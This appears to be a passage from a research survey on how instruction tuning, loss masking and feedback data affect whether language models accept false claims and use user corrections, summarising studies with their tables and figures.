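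More recent comparisons of base and tuned models mostly test whether a model goes along with a false statement in the prompt or gives the answer it learned in pretraining. This is narrower than testing how a model uses feedback, but it is relevant because a correction is also text in the prompt that conflicts with what the model would otherwise say. In these tests, though, the model should ignore the statement. A model that ignores more false statements after tuning may have become better at telling false statements from true ones, or harder to correct in general.

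Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts and stated a false version of each in 19 ways. For example, one version says outright that London is the capital of France, and another says that the speaker's brother believes it. After each statement, the model was asked whether the capital was Paris and whether it was London. It counted as following the false claim only if it answered no to Paris and yes to London. The researchers asked both questions because some models are biased towards "no". They used only facts that the model got right without the false claim.

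Tuned models generally followed the false claims as often as their base versions or less often. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version followed them 18.1% more. Across models, commands such as "Remember that...", formal language and appeals to authority were unusually persuasive, while questions, hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were unusually weak. People often phrase corrections politely, as a question or with a "might", so models may give these corrections less weight too.

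### Terse claims and fluent passages

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared one-sentence falsehoods with longer passages. In one example, a single sentence says that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The longer version adds that he was drafted into the NBA and is celebrated for his play on the court. The table shows how often three small models followed the false claim:

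| Model | One sentence: base → tuned | Passage: base → tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false claim, but they still accepted nearly all of the false passages. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict (2026)* suggests, based on earlier research, that this is because clumsily substituting one name for another makes a claim look implausible, while a fluent passage has no such flaw. In one study it cites, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

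However, the two kinds of prompt differ in more than plausibility. The short prompt states the false claim and then repeats its opening words for the model to complete. A model that continues the repetition counts as following the claim, so copying may account for some of the base models' high rates. The longer prompt repeats the false answer three to five times and ends in a question-and-answer format. Isolating the effect of fluency would require using the same repetition and ending in both prompts.

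### The same attention heads with different weights

Pandere and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current position, to see what tuning had changed. Context heads push the model towards the answer in the prompt, memory heads push it towards the answer it learned in training, and many heads do some of both.

To find the important heads, the researchers measured how far a small change in each head's output moved the model between the two answers:

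L = score of the answer in the prompt − score of the remembered answer

A head is more important if changing its output has a larger effect on L. On the one-sentence claims, the base and tuned versions of each model shared eight or nine of their ten most important heads. Only two or three heads per model family switched between mainly favoring the prompt and mainly favoring memory. The connections between heads were less stable, especially in Qwen, but still overlapped far more than expected by chance.

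To test whether these heads affected the answers, the team suppressed the top five context heads. In the base models, this lowered the rate of following the false claim by 31 points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Suppressing five random heads from the same part of the network made almost no difference on average. Suppressing the context heads had smaller effects in the tuned models, of 10 to 34 points, partly because these models already followed the claim less often.

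So tuning seems to have reduced the influence of text in the prompt without removing the attention heads that use it. That fits the results with passages, where the same tuned models still followed the prompt almost every time. If corrections depend on the same heads, a tuned model that ignores a short correction may still be able to use it when more explanation is added. But the experiment covered only single-word facts, most of them about which sport an athlete plays, and a comment on a faulty step in a calculation may not involve a stored fact at all.

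### More stable beliefs

A model may also resist a correction because tuning has made its existing answer more stable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, call a belief stable if the model's support for it persists when other statements come first. Their measure works like this:

1. A classifier reads the model's internal state for each statement and labels it as believed, disbelieved or neither.
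2. For a believed statement P, the researchers pair P with every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, in the form "Given x, P."
3. The classifier estimates the model's support for P in each pair.
4. The stability of P is the share of pairs in which that support stays above a threshold.

For example, suppose P is "Oslo is in Norway" and there are 100 other statements. If support for P stays above the threshold with 88 of them, P's stability is 0.88.

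Dies and colleagues compared 12 base models with their tuned versions on cities, medicines and word definitions, using only statements that both versions believed. Average stability was higher after tuning in 28 of the 36 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely.

Higher stability may only mean that a model is harder to distract, not that it resists feedback. Most of the other statements have little to do with P, as when a model reads about a city in India and still places Oslo in Norway. The researchers also challenged tuned models three times in a row and measured how much their confidence changed. Less stable beliefs changed more in 30 of 36 settings, but the result was clearly different from zero in only 11 of those. The measure counted increases in confidence as well as decreases, so it gives only weak evidence about how readily a model gives up an answer when someone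 objects.

### False claims in the user's turn

These results suggest that tuning makes models more skeptical of what they read. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, found the opposite when the false text came from the user. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with a paragraph, in either the user's turn or the assistant's, that argued for a wrong option. They counted how often a model chose that option on questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph.

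The results below are for questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries:

| Model | User's turn: base → tuned | Assistant's turn: base → tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% → 77.3% | 66.4% → 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% → 92.4% | 65.9% → 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% → 84.6% | 78.7% → 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% → 84.3% | 62.4% → 82.9% |

Acceptance of false claims in the user's turn rose in all four pairs. It also rose on the other two question sets and with misinformation that appealed to emotion or credibility. Han and colleagues describe a shift in influence from the assistant's turn to the user's, but in this table only Llama 3 became less receptive to the assistant's turn. The other three became more receptive to both, with a larger increase for the user's turn.

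Part of the increase may come from better instruction following. The researchers told models to choose the correct answer "based on the document", and the document was the false paragraph. A model that follows instructions better should therefore choose the wrong option more often, even if it gives users' claims no more weight than before. When the researchers also told models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's acceptance rate on these questions fell by about 69%. The open models' rates barely changed, so this explanation may not apply to them.

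Base models also have no standard format for marking who is speaking. Han and colleagues made up markers for them, while the tuned models used the formats they had been trained on, so some of the difference may come from how well each model parsed the layout of the conversation.

### Do wording and speaker explain the difference?

The studies of false claims differ in both the form of the text and its place in the prompt:

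| Study | False text | Place in the prompt | Change after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues | One claim in 19 wordings | Before a yes-or-no question | Mostly followed less |
| Pandere and colleagues | One sentence | Plain text with no speaker | Followed much less |
| Pandere and colleagues | Fluent passage | Plain text with no speaker | Followed slightly less |
| Han and colleagues | Paragraph of argument | User's turn | Followed more |

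Wording explains some of the disagreement. Short contradictions lost much of their influence after tuning, while longer and better supported ones kept most of theirs. But wording doesn't explain why acceptance rose in the experiment by Han and colleagues, who also used a developed argument. *Rewired or Gated?* could hardly have found such a rise, because the base models already followed at least 98% of its passages.

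The speaker probably matters too. For every model in the table from Han and colleagues, acceptance of the same paragraph of misinformation increased more when it was in the user's turn than in the assistant's. Pandere and colleagues used no chat format, so their tuned models had no sign that a user was speaking. The speaker may matter less when the text is longer, since the gap between the user's and the assistant's turns shrank in most cases when Han and colleagues extended the misinformation to two or three paragraphs.

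A single experiment could test both explanations by giving the same base and tuned models a short claim and a full passage, each with and without a marked user turn, while keeping the question and instructions fixed. For now, a combination of wording and speaker is a plausible explanation, but the studies also used different models, questions and instructions.

None of these studies tested ordinary criticism, which usually contradicts an answer the model has just given. A tuned model may discount a message such as "No, it's 35" because it is short, or accept it because it comes from the user. Adding a reason may make the message more persuasive, but the results with fluent passages suggest that it would do the same for a false correction.

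### Training examples that don't require the user's text

Tuned models can also overlook information in the user's turn. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to find it. Most tuned models made more errors than their base versions when the prompt used the normal chat format. Removing the markers for the user's and assistant's turns restored most of the lost accuracy. For Llama 2 13B Chat, recall rose from 92.1% to 95.8%.

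In each model, the same markers also reduced a selected head's attention to the user's text. The studies used different tasks, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that tuned models give more weight to the user. Han and colleagues gave the model a short argument about the question it had to answer, while Wang, Bai and colleagues measured whether it could find one sentence among many irrelevant ones. A user's objection is usually more like the short argument, unless it is buried in a long message.

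Wang, Bai and colleagues trace the loss to examples that a model can answer without using the text it has been given. For example, a training prompt might contain a passage saying that Paris is the capital of France and then ask for the capital. The model can copy the answer from the passage or recall it from pretraining, and training rewards both equally. If most examples are like this, training does little to teach the model to rely on the passage.

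Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT depended strongly on the user's text, by the researchers' main measure, which is based on attention. The figures were 18% for UltraChat and 23% for WizardLM, two other widely used datasets. The researchers marked the strongly dependent examples with a special token during training and added the same token to every test prompt. Recall of the hidden sentence rose from 33.8% to 70.1% for Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT. Gains on ordinary reading-comprehension tests were much smaller, mostly one to three points.

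In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that models' reliance on text in the prompt rose at first during instruction tuning and then fell, even while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The decline appeared with several datasets and in the Llama, Mistral and Pythia model families. In a workshop version of the work, Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples whose supplied text agrees with what the model already knows. The remedies they tried had limited success.

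If this explanation is right, changing the training examples should change how much a model relies on the prompt. Lee, Yoon and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* by training models either with or without supplied text. Models trained with it attended more to the supplied text, kept their answers closer to it and relied less on memory. This is more direct evidence about training data than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers controlled whether the examples came with supporting text. However, they tested how models use supplied knowledge, and responding to a correction also requires a model to give up or repair something it has already written.

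## Training on multi-turn conversations

If many instruction-tuning examples do little to teach a model to rely on the user's text, training it on conversations in which people respond to its answers may help. Whether this teaches the model to use feedback depends partly on which turns it is trained to write.

### Which turns carry the loss

In supervised training, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so reducing the loss makes that token more probable. A mask sets which tokens count:

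L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if the model should learn to write it and 0 if it only serves as context.

User messages normally get a 0, as in Amazon's recipe and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same rule to agents, assigning a 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and a 0 to prompts and tool results.

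The rules don't consider whether the assistant's text was correct. Here is a four-turn conversation about the pens from earlier, with two possible masks:

| Turn | Content | Loss on every assistant turn | Loss on the last turn only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The user asks what 12 pens cost at £2 for a pack of three | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The model multiplies 12 by £2 and answers £24 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | The user objects that £2 buys a whole pack | 0 | 0 |
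| 4 | The model counts four packs and answers £8 | 1 | 1 |

With a loss on every assistant turn, this conversation works like two training examples. One teaches the model to answer £8 after the question, the wrong answer and the objection. The other teaches it to answer £24 after the question alone, which is all the next user will have written. Training also pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer if it previously gave that answer a low probability. The loss on £24 is about 3.0 if its probability was 5%, compared with 0.7 if it was 50%.

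*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on all the assistant replies in WildFeedback, a set of real ChatGPT conversations. Users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of single answers, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, and its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Some of the replies came from older, weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which probably explains part of the drop. The paper didn't test whether masking the criticized replies would have prevented the drop.

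Computing the loss only on the last turn avoids training on the £24 answer. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) does this for conversations between characters. But it also means the model isn't trained on good answers earlier in the conversation.

Another option is to mask only the mistakes. *Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024) masks a wrong first answer and computes the loss only on the check that follows and the corrected answer. This is meant to teach the model to fix its errors without also teaching it to make them. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) and *AskToAct* (2025) use similar masks.

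Developers have to find a mistake before they can mask it. *SWE-Lego* (2026), a training recipe for coding agents, searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the steps that caused them. It makes an exception for errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, which are a normal part of the work. Masking improved the agent's performance by more than 2 points, though that gain is in general performance, not in how well the agent uses feedback. Ordinary conversations have no error messages, so a developer would have to infer the mistake from the user's objection, which may be wrong.

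### Synthetic conversations in TurnWise

Conversations with useful follow-ups are expensive to collect, so the *TurnWise* researchers generated their own:

1. They took a request from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote further user messages based on that request. Some were paraphrases, which stand for a dissatisfied user trying again, and others were related questions, which stand for a user exploring the topic.
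3. The researchers used these messages as the earlier turns and put the original request last, for a total of two to eight user turns.
4. GPT-4.1 or Qwen3 32B wrote the assistant's answers.

GPT-4.1 wrote each user message independently. This removes the need to simulate a user and keeps the conversation on topic, but it means that the "dissatisfied" user never reacts to anything in an answer. In the pens example, such a user might ask what a dozen pens cost and then ask for the price of 12, without mentioning that £24 was wrong. The last request also makes sense by itself, so the model can answer it without using the earlier turns. Some training mixtures also included "self-talk", in which a model plays a user who amends an instruction, asks for clarification or builds on an answer.

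Each model answered the same request twice, once on its own and once after up to seven related exchanges, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. A score below 50% means the model did worse with the earlier conversation in view. Strong models can do badly on this test. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2% and GPT-5.2 47.6%, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 53.2%.

The training experiments used Olmo 3 7B, an open model. "Mixed" conversations combine the two kinds of synthetic data. The one-turn rows show results from training on the same mixed data, with each conversation cut to a single exchange.

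| Training data | Self-comparison | IFEval | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model, nothing added | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 TurnWise conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 mixed conversations | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + 10,000 mixed, cut to one turn | 40.2 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| Preference tuning, single-turn data only | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 mixed conversations | 40.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
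| + 10,000 mixed, cut to one turn | 38.9 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
| + 20,000 mixed conversations | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Supervised training on 10,000 TurnWise conversations raised the self-comparison score by 12.8 points but lowered IFEval by 4.6 and MMLU by 5.3. Adding 20,000 mixed conversations to preference tuning raised the self-comparison score by 9.2 points and barely changed the other two. The researchers suggest that supervised training is more sensitive to the quality of the model that wrote the data, and that preference tuning depends less on the absolute quality of the answers.

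One-turn data alone produced most of the improvement. In supervised training, it led to a gain of 10.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the full mixed conversations. In preference tuning, the gains were 3.9 and 5.9 points. The additional turns mattered more when the researchers compared the supervised models' answers with GPT-4's on the same requests, with no earlier conversation. The score on that test rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with one-turn data and to 20.7 with full conversations.

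These scores don't measure how well a model learns from feedback, because the test's follow-up turns are related requests, not criticisms. A model could do well by ignoring the earlier conversation. In a version where the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the earlier answers, the best preference-tuned model's score fell only from 44.2 to 42.7, but no user pointed out what was wrong with those answers in this version either.

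### Giving unreliable examples less weight

Logs of real conversations contain genuine objections but also many poor answers. *ReSURE* (Du, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on several sets of conversations and scored it on MT-Bench, a test of short chats that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT, whose formatting fault had affected Vicuna in MINT, lowered the score from 7.13 to 6.08. OpenAssistant lowered it to 6.20, while WildChat left it almost unchanged.

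The paper describes the ShareGPT result as harm from additional data, but it compares a model trained on ShareGPT with one that wasn't, without varying the amount of ShareGPT data. A separate experiment did increase the amount of data, by adding a medium-quality and then a low-quality set to a high-quality one. With ordinary fine-tuning on these mixtures, the score on a longer version of MT-Bench fell from 6.64 to 5.74. Average data quality fell as quantity rose, so this experiment can't separate their effects either.

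ReSURE reduces the influence of examples with unusually high loss. It groups them by how many turns they contain, because later turns are usually harder to predict, and keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss for each group. The threshold is τ = μ + σ. An example with loss l above τ gets the weight

w = exp(−(l − τ) / τ)

If μ is 1.2 and σ is 0.3, for instance, the threshold is 1.5. An example with a loss of 1.4 keeps its full weight, and one with a loss of 3.0 gets a weight of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. A minimum weight, set from the other examples in the batch, ensures that every example keeps some influence. ReSURE also excludes the high-loss examples from the running averages, so a series of bad examples doesn't raise the threshold.

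The model trained on ShareGPT with ReSURE scored 7.83 on MT-Bench, above the untrained model. It's less clear that the weights caused the improvement. On another data set, ChatAlpaca, the model scored 6.97 with ordinary fine-tuning and 7.29 with ReSURE. When Du, Xiang and colleagues removed the loss statistics, so that every example counted equally, it still scored 7.19. About two-thirds of ReSURE's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to come from some other difference between the training setups.

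Loss is also an imperfect measure of quality. If the model already tends to answer £24, that wrong answer has a low loss and keeps its full weight. A correct revision to which the model assigns a low probability has a high loss, so ReSURE may reduce its weight even though training on it would help the model most. The ReSURE experiments measured general conversation quality, so they don't show how often this happens.

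### Selecting whole conversations

In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) tried to remove poor conversations before training. In a set of banking conversations, they found that later turns often drifted from the user's original request, many conversations ended in long stretches of small talk, and some answers ignored the requested format. A filter that rates each answer separately can miss the first two problems, because a polite reply may look fine on its own.

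Their method, MDS, selects conversations in two stages. It first groups them by the average meaning of the user's messages and picks typical examples from each group while avoiding near-duplicates. A model then checks whether each answer takes the form that the question calls for, such as steps for a troubleshooting request. It also lists the entities, such as people, products or places, that each answer mentions, and MDS calculates:

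score = share the user has already mentioned + share absent from earlier answers

An answer with four entities, three of them from the user's messages and two not in earlier answers, would score 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. MDS averages this score over the conversation and keeps the highest-scoring conversations in each group.

Li, Zhang and Ye used it to choose 10,000 conversations from Baize, a set of about 54,000, and trained two 8-billion-parameter models on them. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, out of 10, on three tests of conversation:

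| Model and test | Untrained | All of Baize | MDS selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Eval | 8.04 | 8.09 | 8.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, ConsistentChat | 8.11 | 8.42 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, TopDial | 7.12 | 6.61 | 7.12 |
| Qwen3 8B, MT-Eval | 7.81 | 7.90 | 8.16 |
| Qwen3 8B, ConsistentChat | 6.68 | 8.28 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 8B, TopDial | 7.71 | 7.14 | 7.32 |

Training on the selected conversations gave better results than training on the full set every time, with less than a fifth of the data. On TopDial, though, the selection only limited the harm from training. Llama 3 did no better than before training, and Qwen3 did worse.

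A selection rule for general conversation may also discard useful corrections. A revised answer usually repeats most of the entities in the flawed one, so it scores low for new entities even if it fixes the error. Compared with other selection methods, MDS reduced topic drift but made little difference to contradictions, which the researchers list as its main limitation. A filter that removed every contradiction would be worse for learning from feedback, because a good revision contradicts the answer it replaces.

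### Collections of real complaints

Estimates of how often users correct a chatbot depend on the definition. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as another attempt with feedback, and 83% of those after the fifth turn. This category includes messages that only add detail to a request. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024) used a narrower definition and found dissatisfaction in about 9% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations.

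Detecting feedback automatically adds further uncertainty. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 109 conversations by hand in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found that GPT-4o mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. They also found that positive feedback was rare and that users sometimes praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

Shi and colleagues turned the complaints into 20,281 preference pairs. In the version built with GPT-4, the criticized reply is the worse answer. GPT-4 summarizes what the user wanted and uses the summary to write a better one. The training prompt is the conversation up to the criticized reply, so it leaves out the complaint. In the pens example, this would produce the same preference pair as before. Training on that pair can produce uptake in the weights, but it gives the model no practice at responding to the user's objection.

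After training on these WildFeedback pairs, Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 34.2%. It rose almost as much, to 32.2%, with preference pairs that GPT-4 had written for prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard data set, without any user complaints. Qwen2 7B did slightly better with UltraFeedback (40.6%) than with WildFeedback (39.4%). Most of the improvement with GPT-4's answers therefore doesn't seem to depend on real complaints. When the models being trained wrote the answers themselves, both did better with WildFeedback.

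A more direct test is to have the same model rewrite criticized answers with and without the complaint, and then train on each set. Jin and colleagues did this with preference tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, and Liu and colleagues did it with supervised training on answers by GPT-4o mini. The results below all use conversations from WildChat:

| Study and trained model | Test | Rewritten without complaint | Rewritten with complaint |
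| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Simulated user ratings | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna 7B | MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Liu and colleagues, Vicuna 7B | WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

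Using the complaints improved performance on the short questions in MT-Bench but reduced it on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more detailed. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which can make it follow explicit instructions less closely. The vegan pasta example from the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows how this could happen. If the rewritten recipe is vegan but the training prompt only asks for pasta, the model learns to add a requirement that most users don't have.

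Filtering may explain why Jin and colleagues got better results. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. On their test with simulated users, training improved the score by 23.4 points with filtering and by only 2.5 without it. They also gave the model a summary of each user's long-term preferences, which makes a personal request less misleading as training data. However, Llama had rewritten the assistant's side of each conversation, so a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer may not fit the answer that replaced it.

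Jin and colleagues also simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a math solution without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. These benchmarks ask new questions, with no criticism in the prompt. The researchers don't report results for a model trained on solutions rewritten without the comments, so the gain may not come from the feedback.

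### Training with the correction in the prompt

*Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) did keep the correction in the prompt and tested whether models could use it. Online workers told a simulated robot which block to move on a table of similar-looking blocks. When the robot pointed to the wrong one, they corrected it, for example by describing where the right block was relative to the robot's choice. The models received a picture of the table, the instruction, the wrong choice and the correction, and had to locate the right block.

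| Training data | Idefics2 8B, correct after correction | LLaVA 1.5 7B, correct after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 13% |
| Instructions only | 21% | 18% |
| Corrections only | 58% | 7% |
| Both | 26% | 44% |

Choosing at random would be right 10% of the time. Idefics2 initially scored 0%, as would a model that always repeated the rejected choice. Training with corrections greatly improved both models, but the best mixture differed between them. GPT-4o reached 41% without this training, and people reached 75%.

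Despite this improvement, both models were worse at following first instructions after training only on corrections than after training on instructions. Idefics2, for example, chose the right block 21% of the time instead of 33%. Corrections about where to put the block were also harder to learn from. With corrections-only training, Idefics2's average error on this task grew from 4.1 to 7.1 block lengths.

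Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues found that focusing the loss on the relevant tokens improved performance and helped the models generalize to new scenarios, so the choice of mask can affect how well a model uses feedback as well as its general performance. But in these examples, people corrected the robot only when its choice was wrong, so a model could learn to change its answer after every objection, including a mistaken one.

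## Supervised training on critiques and revisions

Researchers can train a model on corrections like those in the block experiment in several ways. Whether the model gets practice at using feedback depends on which part of the record it learns to write.

### Three training objectives

The pens question gives a complete record:

| Part | Symbol | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | x | Pens come in packs of three for £2. What do 12 pens cost? |
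| First answer | y | 12 × £2 = £24 |
| Critique | f | You charged £2 for each pen, but £2 buys a pack of three. |
| Revision | z | 12 pens are four packs, and four packs at £2 cost £8. |

This record can become three different training examples:

1. Predict the revision, with loss −log p(z | x, y, f). The model reads the question, the £24 answer and the critique, and learns to write the £8 answer.
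2. Predict the critique, with loss −log p(f | x, y). The model reads the question and the £24 answer, and learns to write that £2 buys a whole pack.
3. Predict an answer from the feedback it received, with loss −log p(y | x, f). The model reads the question and the critique, and learns to write the £24 answer.

Predicting the revision rewards a model for turning an objection into a better answer. It is the only one of the three that trains the model to use feedback during a conversation, and it matches the last-turn mask described earlier. A low loss doesn't prove that the model used the critique, though, because it may be able to get the £8 answer from the question alone. Tayal and colleagues also warn that models may learn to follow wrong critiques.

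Predicting the critique rewards finding the mistake. The model practises being the reviewer and never sees how a good answer changes after a review.

Learning to predict the £24 answer makes a wrong answer more probable, but only when that particular criticism comes before the question. Other records pair the £8 answer with praise such as "correct and clear", so the model learns which answers go with which feedback. A developer can then put the praise before a new question to ask for an answer that deserves it.

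A simpler option is to train on the question x and the revision z alone, with loss −log p(z | x), which is ordinary instruction tuning. The critique helps produce the data but is not included in the training examples.

### Imitation Learning from Language Feedback

An early method, Imitation Learning from Language Feedback (ILF), combines the revision objective with ordinary instruction tuning. A model answers a question, a person writes feedback, and a second model, the refiner, uses that feedback to write several revisions. Developers select the best revision and fine-tune the original model on the question and that revision, so only the refiner has to use feedback.

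Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to short Python tasks. They started with a 6-billion-parameter code model, which failed all 30 attempts at each of 321 tasks out of 974. For each failed task, annotators chose one of the model's programs that looked easy to repair, described the fault and made the smallest repair that worked. One program added every number in a list instead of every other number. An annotation took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

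The researchers then trained a copy of the model as the refiner on only 44 of these examples. Its revisions passed all the tests 19% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model with one worked example in its prompt. Both figures directly measure uptake in conversation.

Chen and colleagues also gave the untrained model feedback written for other programs, to check that it was using the content of the feedback. The chance that at least one of ten revisions passed fell from 13.8% to 4.0%. They ran this check before training the refiner, so part of the later rise to 19% may have come from the model getting better at repairing programs in general. The refiner also did worse when the feedback covered more bugs.

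Selecting revisions was easy here, because the researchers could run them. They kept one passing revision for each task that had any, which left 78 examples for training the final model. They compared it with models trained on other data:

| Training data | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The data set's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Revisions written by people | 33% | 68% |
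| The refiner's revisions, using human feedback | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's revisions, using its own feedback | 25% | 59% |

These tests used new tasks and no feedback. They show that feedback can improve a model by producing better training examples, but they don't measure whether the final model would respond well to criticism.

The refiner's revisions may have been better training data than the data set's solutions because they were closer to what the model would already write. The original model gave very low probabilities to more of the data set's solutions than the refiner's. The comparison with InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5, is harder to interpret because InstructGPT replaced both the human feedback and the refiner. But Chen and colleagues found that InstructGPT's feedback was less often correct and addressed fewer bugs than human feedback.

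### Selecting revisions without a test

Summaries have no tests to pass, so Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used a model to select revisions. Annotators described the most important fault in each summary of a Reddit post, and an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions. The researchers then asked the same model whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and scored the revision by

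R = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score was 0.75. The researchers averaged this score over five wordings of the question and kept the revision with the highest average.

People preferred the selected revision to a randomly chosen one 56% of the time. Picking the longest revision did better, at 65%, so the model was a fairly weak judge of what people wanted. Selection still increased how often the revision dealt with the fault:

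| Revision | Preferred to the first summary | Fixed the main fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With feedback, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With feedback, selected by the model | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the main fault by 18.8 points but raised the overall preference rate by only 4.5 points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues later found a similar mismatch between fixing a complaint and being preferred in a comparison. In the first row, nearly a third of the revisions fixed the fault although the model had never seen the feedback, which matters for any method that judges critiques by their results.

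Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 5,000 selected revisions. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on human-written summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference is too small to rely on.

They also ran a simpler test of how well models use feedback, in which models had to remove up to three named words from a sentence. The largest base version of GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 35.8%, while no smaller model exceeded 9%. In this test, size affected accuracy far more than instruction tuning did.

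The Python refiner was trained on mistakes made by its own base model. Many later data sets contain corrections of other models' mistakes, and training on these may not prepare a model to correct its own.

### Critique Fine-Tuning

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to write critiques instead of answers. They took 50,000 questions with answers from WebInstruct, a collection from educational and quiz websites that is about two-thirds mathematics. Other language models had extracted and rewritten the answers without checking them. GPT-4o wrote the critiques, explaining what was right or wrong with each answer and ending with a verdict. It judged about 56% of the answers correct, although the paper elsewhere gives an error rate above 50%.

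The researchers compared this with three kinds of imitation, using 50,000 examples each time. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
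| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Wrong answers do less harm when a model learns to critique them than when it learns to imitate them. Training on the original answers made all three models worse, while training on critiques of the same kind of answers improved all three. A comparison with two other data sets supports this. Of the three sets, WebInstruct gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the worst results when the model learned to imitate answers and the best when it learned to write critiques.

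The other variations also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on critiques of the model's own answers gave 55.1% accuracy, close to the 57.1% from critiques of the WebInstruct answers. Shorter critiques, about as long as ordinary answers, gave 55.2%, so the extra length explains little of the gain. Adding 50,000 high-quality worked solutions from another data set lowered accuracy to 54.8%.

The choice of critic mattered more. Accuracy was 52.0% when the critiques came from the weaker GPT-4o mini. Wang, Yue and Chen compare this with the 40.4% from training on checked answers, but it is only 1.6 points above the accuracy of the model trained to imitate GPT-4o's own answers. Even the stronger critic, GPT-4o, made errors in about 20% of the 50 critiques they read. In one, it approved a solution with an algebra mistake.

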